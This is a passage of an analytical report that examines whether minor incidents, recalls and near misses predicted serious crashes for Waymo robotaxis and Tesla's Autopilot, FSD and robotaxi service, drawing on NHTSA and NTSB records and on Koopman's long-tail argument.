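A later incident had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus loading children. The software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the scene from video and reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The November correction couldn't have prevented this, because the software had stopped the car and it drove on because of the assistant's answer.

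In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a fix worked, covering 2,895 Waymos. Most of the school-bus incidents the agency knew of happened after Waymo finished the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

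The fact that most of the incidents came after the repair is weaker evidence than it appears, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair, while the period since then includes around nine months of school and a larger fleet. The rate per school day could have fallen by three quarters and still left more incidents after the repair than before it. Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it, and schools were closed for much of the summer. Still, the cars clearly kept passing buses after Waymo had declared the fault fixed.

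### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car, but still drove into the water. Entering deep water can cause a loss of control. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from higher-speed roads at times and places with a risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists this as a temporary remedy, with the final one still in development.

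CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April limits applied only to faster roads, so they may have worked as designed while cars drove into water on slower ones.

The freeway problem began that April in Phoenix, where six Waymos drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, one on April 11 and five on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation responded to closures. Then, on May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have prioritised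 avoiding another freeway hazard over staying out of the zone. Better handling of planned closures would do little to prevent the second kind of failure.

Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo with his fiancée when it drove through a construction zone that month, told CBS News that the car sped up despite signs, lights and police ahead. He thought they were going to die.

Waymo halted freeway driving again. Its next remedy made the software better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. It also gave remote assistants more ways to help. Freeway service began to resume on June 25, and every driverless car had the new software by June 29.

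On November 5, three Waymos entered an active closure on US-101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports, based on video of the incident, that an officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down.

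The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the latest incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets.

Waymo issued two more recalls on November 19, each covering its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight related incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none with a collision or injury, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo had no remedy yet beyond staying off freeways.

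By these counts, Waymo's cars entered closed roads or lanes on freeways 13 times before the June repair and 11 times in the 40 days after October 1. Outsiders can't calculate a rate without Waymo's freeway mileage, which probably grew as the company added Miami and Austin. Waymo's list also starts in October, three months after freeway driving resumed. Perhaps the June repair held until something changed, or perhaps the list covers only incidents with one particular cause. In its statement, covered in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo attributed these incidents to "unusual circumstances" without explaining further.

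The other November recall followed a collision on May 8, 2026, at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle emerging from behind an obstruction. Waymo finished updating its cars for this fault six months after the collision. In 2018, Uber's software similarly failed to use information it had already detected, discarding Elaine Herzberg's past positions each time it reclassified her.

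### The child in Santa Monica

None of the eight recalls covers the January 2026 collision in Santa Monica, where a Waymo hit a nine-year-old during the morning drop-off, within two blocks of an elementary school. The car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked and, by the company's account, had slowed to under 6 mph at impact. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars were nearby. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the child running out from behind a double-parked SUV. In the NTSB's preliminary account, summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and the one ahead.

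She fell, then walked to the kerb, and a remote assistant called 911. Waymo said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the software's quick reaction prevented a much worse injury.

But Waymo's comparison only covers what happened after she appeared. NHTSA is also asking whether the car should have been driving more cautiously beforehand, given the time of day, the children and the parked cars. A car's stopping distance is proportional to the square of its speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes more distance (17² − 6² = 253) than stopping from 15 mph (15² = 225). A car approaching at 15 mph and braking just as hard from the same point would therefore have stopped before reaching her. A human driver who had noticed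 the school might well have been going that slowly, but Waymo's model assumes the human was also driving at 17 mph.

The NTSB is also investigating the Santa Monica collision and the Austin school-bus incidents. In November 2026, press reports still listed the NHTSA and NTSB inquiries into the collision, along with NHTSA's new query about the school-bus repair.

### Instance or class

On a favourable reading, Waymo's minor incidents worked as a warning system should. After a scraped pickup, a dented bumper and a car that edged past a bus, Waymo found the fault behind each and changed something before anyone was badly hurt. The repairs were often fast. None of the accounts of the eight recalls includes a serious injury, although the May 8 collision could easily have caused one.

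Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, sees the same record as a series of failed quick fixes. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written in June 2026, before the freeway problem returned in the autumn, he wrote that the failures called Waymo's testing of its fixes into question. He asked whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained system replaces many separately engineered parts, had made faults harder to repair, and how many other quick fixes had failed without a news story or a recall. Repairs that work don't make the news either, which biases the record in the opposite direction.

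Each reading fits some of the faults better than others. The pickup, the pole and the chains were physical objects that the software mispredicted or discounted. Engineers can replay such a collision with many small variations and see whether the new software avoids it. No public record shows these faults recurring, although few people may have looked.

Errors around school buses, construction zones and police signals are harder to fix because the danger depends on rules and temporary arrangements that a car can get wrong in many ways. Waymos passed school buses in the autumn of 2025 because of a prediction change, and again in January because a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. On freeways the cars missed closure signs, drove between cones, and tried to pass a police roadblock. Each repair seems to have addressed the cause that engineers found in the logs, but the same dangerous behaviour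 then came back, at least sometimes for a different reason.

So Koopman's criticism is fair for these hazards, although Waymo's repairs may have made the events less frequent without eliminating them. Waymo has not published the rates that would show whether they did. The rate may well have fallen for school buses, but a large improvement for freeway closures is hard to believe after 11 incidents in 40 days.

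This affects how useful a precursor is, because fixing the fault it reveals prevents a serious crash only if no other fault can cause the same crash. If a car fails to stop for a school bus, that is also evidence that the software has little safety margin around school buses and may fail there for other reasons. An engineer who fixes only the first cause may leave the others in place.

Operating restrictions avoid this problem because they don't depend on finding the cause. A robotaxi kept off freeways won't hit a freeway construction worker, even if its software hasn't been fixed. Waymo has used such restrictions for floods and freeways, though it reopened the freeways within about five weeks in the early summer, and it declined a request from Austin's schools for a restriction. Restrictions reduce rides and revenue, and the flooded streets in May suggest that they also fail when drawn too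 narrowly.

### A good injury record and a freeway ban

When reporters asked about the school-bus inquiry in December 2025, Waymo pointed to its fivefold reduction in injury crashes. California still banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026, over incidents in which nobody was hurt.

The two positions don't contradict each other, because the crash comparison excludes freeways. Freeway driving also leaves less time to correct an error. Andrew Hawkins, an editor at The Verge, said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that delay in reaching remote staff becomes a serious issue at 70 mph. At that speed, a car travels nearly 100 metres during a three-second exchange with a remote assistant, so the extra remote help in the June remedy is less useful on a freeway than on a city street.

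The injury record does cover the roads where school buses run, but a problem there can be hard to detect because one more serious crash would barely change the overall figure. Waymo has had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If one of its cars hit and seriously injured a child beside a bus, its reduction in serious crashes would fall from 95% to 93%. Parents and regulators would be right to care about the 20 citations in Austin even while that figure stayed the same.

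The DMV's conditions for lifting the ban are broader than any of Waymo's repairs so far. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, not just that they have stopped driving between the cones near Burlingame.

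## Do earlier events predict serious crashes with Tesla's driver assistance?

Unlike Waymo's software, Tesla's driver assistance runs in cars that customers own and must supervise. It comes in two versions, both Level 2. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a set speed. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also turns, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights. Tesla also runs a robotaxi service, launched in Austin in June 2025.

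### Why nobody can count the small events

NHTSA doesn't require reports of minor Level 2 crashes, and Tesla doesn't learn of many of them. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla's cars generally send crash data only when an airbag, seat-belt tensioner or similar device fires. Airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021. Tesla may not learn of even a severe crash if there is no mobile signal or the impact breaks the antenna.

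There are even fewer records of near misses. If an owner grabs the wheel to keep the car from drifting into a barrier, no rule requires anyone to report it, so NHTSA finds out only if the owner complains.

Tesla also redacts most of the detail in its crash reports. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla had filed nearly 4,000 Level 2 crash reports, about 85% of the industry's total, and redacted the narrative in 99.9% of them. Tesla withholds the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area as well. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost no narratives. Tesla's large share of the reports doesn't show that its system is more dangerous, because its customers probably drive the most assisted miles and most other carmakers learn of crashes mainly from customers' claims.

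Because so few minor events are on record, it is more useful to ask whether earlier events warned of particular failures. The best evidence on this comes from crashes that the NTSB and NHTSA investigated in detail.

### Crossing trailers

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a trailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the driver. The NTSB found that the system wasn't designed to detect crossing traffic and that the driver had relied on it too heavily. According to AgriNews (2023), NHTSA closed its own inquiry without seeking a recall but criticised how Tesla marketed Autopilot.

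In March 2019, a Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a trailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing its driver. After the earlier fatal crash in Williston, the NTSB had asked carmakers to restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for, and it criticized Tesla for not doing so. In another fatal crash, in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

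The Williston crash clearly showed how the later two could happen, but it was already fatal. Crashes of this kind may almost never be minor. The side of a trailer sits at about the height of a car's windscreen, so the car's front passes underneath and the trailer strikes the cabin. At highway speed, either the driver brakes in time or someone is likely to die. The cases where drivers braked in time might have given an earlier warning, but nobody collected them.

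### The barrier in Mountain View

In March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane on US-101 in Mountain View, California, accelerated, and at about 71 mph hit a barrier where an exit lane splits from the freeway. The driver, Walter Huang, died. The NTSB attributed the steering error to limits in the software and found that Huang was probably distracted by a game on his phone.

Huang had told his family that Autopilot had swerved towards the same barrier on earlier trips. He had corrected the steering each time. These swerves are the best example in Tesla's record of harmless errors preceding a serious crash, because Autopilot made the same error in the same place. They would not have appeared in any public count. Huang knew about the swerves but apparently kept trusting the system there.

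The crash also shows how much luck affects severity. Eleven days earlier, another car had crushed the cushion at the end of the barrier, and its driver survived. The state hadn't replaced it when Huang crashed, and the NTSB concluded that the damaged cushion made his injuries worse.

### Stopped emergency vehicles

In January 2018, a Model S on Autopilot hit the back of a fire engine parked on a freeway in Culver City, California, at about 31 mph. Unlike the trailer crashes, this type of failure caused an early collision in which nobody was hurt, though it clearly could have killed a firefighter or the driver.

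NHTSA opened an inquiry in August 2021 after an "accumulation of crashes". The inquiry initially covered 11 crashes at emergency scenes, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. By June 2022 it covered 16. Fortune (2022) reported that in most of them the car sounded a collision alert just before impact, and that Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the crash on average. That is too late to help a driver who isn't already watching.

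The warnings have been clear for years, but the problem may continue. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed this.

If his account is right, there were also warnings about sleeping drivers. Digital Trends describes a driver filmed in July 2026 apparently asleep on a Canadian highway with two children in the car, and a US congressman who cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers. Tesla's owner's manual says the cabin camera's monitoring won't activate if the driver wears sunglasses or the light is poor. Like the phone violations at Uber, such videos show that people are failing to supervise the software, but not which software error will lead to a serious crash.

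### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For the 446 that happened between January 2018 and August 2022, it analysed videos, event recorders and logs in detail. For the other 510, which happened up to August 2023, it relied mostly on Tesla's narratives. NHTSA then sorted the crashes by what went wrong.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
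|---|---|---|
| Tesla's front hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, usually on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver unknowingly switched off the automatic steering | 111 | 0 |
| Early "Beta" version of FSD in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: Autopilot not fully engaged, or unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Excluded: cause unclear | 131 | 4 |

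After exclusions, frontal impacts made up 36% of crashes but 13 of the 14 fatal ones. The slippery-road and switched-off-steering groups together had 256 crashes and no deaths. Halving those 256 crashes would have made Tesla's record look far better without preventing any deaths.

The share of crashes that were fatal was steadier within the frontal group. It was 6.3% (9 of 143) in the detailed analysis and 5.9% (4 of 68) in the later one. This is the most favourable evidence for rate prediction in Tesla's record. It suggests that when the mechanism stays the same, the number of less severe crashes may give a fair idea of how many people will die. But the later group had only four fatal crashes, so the true share could easily be 2% or 14%. The non-fatal crashes were also far from minor, since most had to be severe enough to come to NHTSA's attention.

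Driver inattention was a common cause of the frontal crashes. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them, and in 59 an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact. In 82% of the crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Many of these drivers had been passing Tesla's attention checks. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks with a system that would operate almost anywhere.

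Because of gaps in Tesla's data, NHTSA based its finding on whether the hazard had been visible and whether the driver could have avoided it, rather than on crash rates. It found a defect because the same mechanism recurred across crashes, but it needed hundreds of crashes and more than two years to find it.

### A complaint that led to no crashes

Complaints about cars braking suddenly at speed with nothing ahead, among the most common about Autopilot, turned out to have little connection to serious harm. NHTSA began investigating the problem in 2022 and has since closed the inquiry, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", though it said this did not rule out a defect. *NHTSA Closes 2022 Tesla Phantom Braking Probe*, by Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories, reports that complaints peaked at 314 in early 2022 and fell to 3 in the first half of 2026, with no collisions linked to the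 problem.

Drivers report needless braking because it frightens them. If the car fails to see a stopped fire engine, an inattentive driver won't notice the fault until the car crashes. The less dangerous fault can therefore draw more complaints.

### Did the 2023 recall work?

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software update with more prominent alerts, extra checks and suspensions for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. By January 2026 it had updated 98.8% of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

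That measures delivery of the update, not whether it worked. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars, all in the three main groups from the earlier analysis. NHTSA also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. When its engineers covered the cabin camera, they could not find a difference in when the warnings started before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

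Twenty crashes may be an improvement. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had put 216 crashes into those three groups, or about 18 a month, while the 20 came from a little over four months, or fewer than five a month. But the update reached cars gradually, reports arrive late, and the list was probably incomplete. Without data on miles driven before and after the update, nobody outside Tesla can tell how much it helped.

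### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility and at red lights

NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2024 after four reports of FSD crashes in sun glare, fog or dust. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, which left FSD relying only on cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD didn't warn the driver that its cameras were impaired until immediately before impact, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

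The order of these crashes is poor evidence that earlier events predict serious ones. The fatal crash, in which a Tesla hit a pedestrian, happened in November 2023, before the other three crashes that prompted the inquiry. Tesla reported it the following June and began work on an improved warning system a day later. Tesla estimated that the improvement might have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes Tesla may have underreported such crashes because of gaps in how it labelled its data. Electrek reported that the agency was examining six more possible cases and had widened the inquiry to about 3.2 million vehicles.

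The inquiry into traffic violations offers more hope of learning from small events. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes 58 incidents in which FSD ran red lights, crossed into oncoming lanes or broke other rules. Fourteen were crashes, which injured 23 people and killed none. Of the 58 reports, 44 were complaints to the agency, and only three of those involved a crash. Running a red light can easily kill someone, so NHTSA was acting on events that could easily have caused serious injuries before it knew of any deaths.

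Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. Different drivers experienced the same error there, which is strong evidence of a software fault. Huang's car also swerved repeatedly at one place, but only he and his family knew about it. Tesla has taken action at the Joppa junction, but FSD may still misread similar lights elsewhere.

People are still dying in crashes where these systems were reported as engaged. Journalists have begun to match Tesla's redacted filings with local news of fatal crashes, using the town, vehicle and time. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the latest cases. This method can show that someone died, but not whether the software repeated an earlier error, because the narrative and version number are missing.

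### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla publishes the average distance its cars drive between collisions. It calls a collision "major" if an airbag or another restraint deploys. Its wider definition also includes any impact that changes the car's speed by at least 5 mph in 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. The figures below cover North America over 12 months and come from *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* on Tesla Mag, an enthusiasts' site. The last column is calculated from the other two.

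| Driving | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision | Minor collisions per major one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla on FSD, supervised | 6,006,200 | 1,760,823 | 3.41 |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 685,390 | 2.96 |
| Tesla driven by hand, without them | 845,915 | 285,435 (estimate) | 2.96 |
| Average US vehicle (estimate) | 660,164 | 225,322 (estimate) | 2.93 |

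With FSD, major collisions are about a third as frequent as in hand-driven Teslas with the same safety features, and minor ones are about 40% as frequent, so the two rates seem to vary together. But drivers choose when to use FSD, and they may well switch it off in bad weather or on difficult streets. The figures also measure a human and the software driving together, so they are weak evidence of how the software would drive alone.

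The table is a weaker test of the accident pyramid than it looks. The ratios for the two kinds of manually driven Tesla agree to six digits, which real crash counts would almost never do. Tesla seems to have estimated minor collisions in its older cars by applying the ratio from its newer cars. That estimate assumes the pyramid is true, so it can't be evidence for the pyramid.

Tesla's threshold of a 5 mph change in speed excludes most scrapes, so even its "minor" collisions are not very minor. A "major" collision may injure nobody. Tesla counted 1,579 major collisions on FSD over 9.48 billion miles, but the published figures don't separate out deaths or serious injuries, which are needed to test whether earlier events predict them.

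Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026. Of these, 414 happened off highways, up 186% from the year before. Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than miles. This may be right, but the federal reports combine Autopilot with FSD, and the share of FSD miles on city streets, which have more crashes per mile whoever is driving, also rose from 36% to 42%.

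### Owners' takeover logs

Some Tesla owners record their takeovers on volunteer websites. The sites separate "critical" takeovers, meant to prevent a crash or a dangerous violation, from those made for comfort or convenience, and publish miles per critical takeover for each version of FSD. These logs are the closest equivalent Level 2 cars have to California's disengagement reports. As with those reports, the main weakness is that nobody knows what the software would have done without the takeover.

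The volunteers are also enthusiasts, who may pay closer attention than most drivers, and they decide for themselves which events count as critical. The same owners often keep driving the same streets, so a new version can look better merely because Tesla has fixed problems at their local junctions.

The biggest problem with using the logs to predict serious crashes is that they record only the errors drivers caught. Suppose FSD makes a dangerous error every 500 miles and drivers miss one in 10,000, or one every 5 million miles. A new version makes a dangerous error only every 5,000 miles, but drivers relax and start missing one in 1,000. The log shows a tenfold improvement, but drivers still miss an error every 5 million miles. If they relaxed slightly more, crashes would rise even though the log showed fewer errors.

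The invented numbers are not far from the real scale. At one critical takeover per 500 miles, Tesla's 9.48 billion miles would include about 19 million takeovers, or 12,000 for each major collision. Tiny changes in how often drivers look away would therefore affect the number of major collisions more than almost any change in the takeover rate. Owners' logs can still give useful warning of how a crash could happen, if several people record the same error at the same place and somebody at Tesla reads the logs.

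### What the Level 2 and Level 4 reports have in common

In *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns*, Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025) sorted 2,380 federal crash reports from 2021 to July 2024, covering both kinds of automation, into four groups using k-means clustering, which groups similar records. One group consisted mainly of Level 4 vehicles, about 40% of them stopped before the crash and nearly half at intersections. Level 2 vehicles dominated the other three groups. These were mostly Teslas driving straight ahead on highways, and they often hit something with their front.

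This fits the frontal crashes NHTSA reported and Waymo's many rear-end crashes, and is a reason not to use one kind of vehicle's minor crashes to predict the other's serious ones. But the reporting rules alone would produce much of the contrast, because only the robotaxi companies must report very light contact.

Palit and colleagues also searched each group for association rules, such as "if it is raining, the Tesla usually hits a fixed object". They generated 9,165 rules and ranked them by lift, which measures how much more often two features occur together than they would by chance. The rule with the highest lift, 13.26, is that crashes reported by the robotaxi company Zoox involve Toyotas, which reflects the makeup of Zoox's test fleet rather than any danger.

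Two steps in the data preparation weaken the clusters further. The team filled in missing values with the most common value, which makes records look more alike than they are. They also coded categories such as car make as numbers, so the distance between two makes depends on an arbitrary order. They acknowledge the many unknown values and confidential narratives. The study never tests whether minor crashes precede serious ones, so it can describe how crashes differ but can't support a prediction.

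### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi fleet has to report nearly all its minor collisions because it is a Level 4 service. By February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes in about eight months, with safety monitors on board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Electrek, an electric-car news site, estimated that the fleet had driven roughly 800,000 paid miles, which is one crash every 57,000 miles, according to Grzelewski's *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (2026).

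EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) puts the robotaxis' crash rate at about 3.5, 4 or nearly 9 times the human rate, depending on the benchmark. The "4 times" ratio uses Tesla's figure for human drivers' minor collisions, which leaves out most gentle contacts, so it isn't comparable with robotaxi crash reports. Waymo is a better comparison because it reports crashes under the same rules. Tesla's rate of about 17.5 reported crashes per million miles is about 3.6 times Waymo's, although anything from 2 to 6 times is plausible given chance variation. The Tesla mileage is an estimate that leaves out trips without a paying passenger, so the true gap is probably smaller.

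In May 2026, Tesla removed the redactions from its older robotaxi filings. Electrek counted 17 incidents up to March, all with a safety monitor in the car. EVWire reported that their average speed was 5.9 mph and that in several, another vehicle, a scooter or a bus hit a stationary Tesla. By November, there were 43 reports, with a median speed of 1 mph and none on a highway, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*.

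In five of these minor collisions, a remote operator had taken over the driving, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*. One car hit a metal fence at 8 mph and another hit a construction barrier at 9 mph. An operator who can't judge distances through a video link would be far more dangerous at 40 mph. If Tesla limits remote driving to walking pace, these collisions predict little more than minor damage.

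Tesla's first robotaxi safety report covers 3.1 million miles driven with no employee in the car, up to October 18, 2026. It claims no injuries and no airbag deployments, compared with the 9.1 injury crashes and 4.1 airbag crashes that human drivers would have caused. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) explains that the injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made first contact. Tesla left out a crash in which a third vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and the third vehicle's occupant went to hospital.

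A September filing from Dallas is harder to classify. According to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a robotaxi hit a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders said they had sought medical care. Tesla may have left this case out because the injury was only alleged or because an employee was in the car.

The cars had no airbag deployments against an expected 4.1. That would happen by luck less than 2% of the time if they were only as safe as human drivers, so the result is mildly reassuring. It is almost no evidence about serious crashes, because human drivers would have had only about half a serious crash over that distance at Waymo's benchmark for Austin. Tesla has since claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that it wasn't clear whether that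 total includes supervised driving.

The minor collisions also come from slower driving than the service may eventually do. Tesla tests its Cybercab on faster roads with human drivers, but it files those crashes as Level 2 and therefore redacts their narratives. One of these crashes happened at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. It is the most relevant to serious injury, but the public can't read its narrative, while the narrative of a Cybercab dropping off a kerb at 3 mph is public.

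As with Waymo and the school buses, the more useful warning may come from incidents without a collision. AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* reported that in October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones and offers three videos as evidence. The review could lead to a full investigation of about 1,000 vehicles, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*. Three videos can't establish how often the cars speed, but speed largely determines whether a child hit by a car survives.

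## Are the worst failures new, or minor errors made larger?

Some serious crashes repeated an error that somebody had already seen, as when Autopilot steered towards the Mountain View barrier. Others, such as Cruise's pedestrian dragging, have no known precedent. People who study automated driving disagree about which pattern is more typical. A company can prevent deaths by studying its small errors if most of the worst failures are repeats, but if most are new, it could fix every error it sees and still leave most of the danger.

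### Many rare surprises

Koopman is the best-known defender of the view that new failures dominate. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), slides for a NASA workshop, he compares two hypothetical fleets. Each fleet encounters a dangerous surprise once every million miles, drives a billion test miles, and has engineers who fix every surprise it encounters.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
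|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds met in testing | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Far more than 1 million | 1.01 million |

Testing could remove nearly all the danger if there were only a few kinds of surprise, but if there are many, fixing about a thousand faults makes the fleet only 1% safer. Koopman calls the second case a heavy tail, meaning that each surprise is rare but together they are common. He suspects that real roads are like this, though he puts a question mark after the claim on his slide.

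Surprises can come from familiar objects in unusual combinations. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should drive on once the pedestrian has crossed, but it should wait for the worker to turn the sign. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain this combination.

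Koopman also defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. By that definition, every mistake that isn't due to broken equipment is an edge case, so the claim that edge cases dominate risk can't be wrong. Tech Brew (2026) noted that Waymo had trouble with school buses, which are too common to count as edge cases in the usual sense. The claim about numbers is more useful because it could be proved false.

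*"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty of making self-driving cars safe to how rarely dangerous events occur among the enormous variety of driving situations. But a common error can also cause rare harm. For example, software might often lose track of pedestrians, but very rarely when one is about to step in front of the car.

### The same errors at higher speed

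The opposing view is that the same errors of perception and planning cause both minor and serious harm, and that speed and luck determine the severity. Waymo has endorsed a cautious version of this view. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues argued in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) that low-severity data "may be informative of high-severity risk" if analysts consider the geometry of each collision.

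"Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data" lists every contact in 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a safety driver. There were 18 real contacts and 29 that occurred only in simulations of what would have happened without a takeover. None was expected to cause severe injuries. Sixteen were rear-end collisions and 15 were angled ones, typically at junctions, but only two of the rear-end collisions were hard enough to set off an airbag, while five of the angled ones were. Angled crashes also account for 24% of fatal collisions on comparable American streets, and rear-end crashes for 5%. The angled contacts should therefore be a better guide to the risk of death, although the two types were almost equally common.

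Speed also accounts for much of the difference between a minor collision and a severe one. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) reviews research in which impact speed was the most direct determinant of a pedestrian's injuries, and suggests that even 30 km/h may be too fast to avoid severe injuries. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies extreme value estimation to simulated near misses. This method also treats small and large events as points on one continuous scale.

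A reader commenting on Koopman's essay drew a comparison with aviation, where minor incidents greatly outnumber accidents. The reader wrote that for every Waymo stuck in floodwater, several had probably driven through shallower water without trouble, and that a company could have learned from those drives.

Koopman would probably agree, since he writes that an event with the potential for severe harm is a safety issue even if nobody gets hurt. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) recommend tracking near misses so that developers can correct their causes before people die. The disagreement is over how much danger remains after a company has done this.

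### Unknown hazardous scenarios

The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the specification or the performance isn't good enough. The Cruise robotaxi's dragging of a pedestrian is a clear example, since Exponent found no fault that could have contributed to it.

Engineers who follow the standard sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They look for triggering conditions, which ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* defines as features of a scenario that set off a reaction that may lead to harm. Sun glare that blinds a camera would be one. Finding a trigger turns an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one that they can work on. They must then show that the car is sufficiently unlikely to meet the unknown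 hazardous scenarios that remain.

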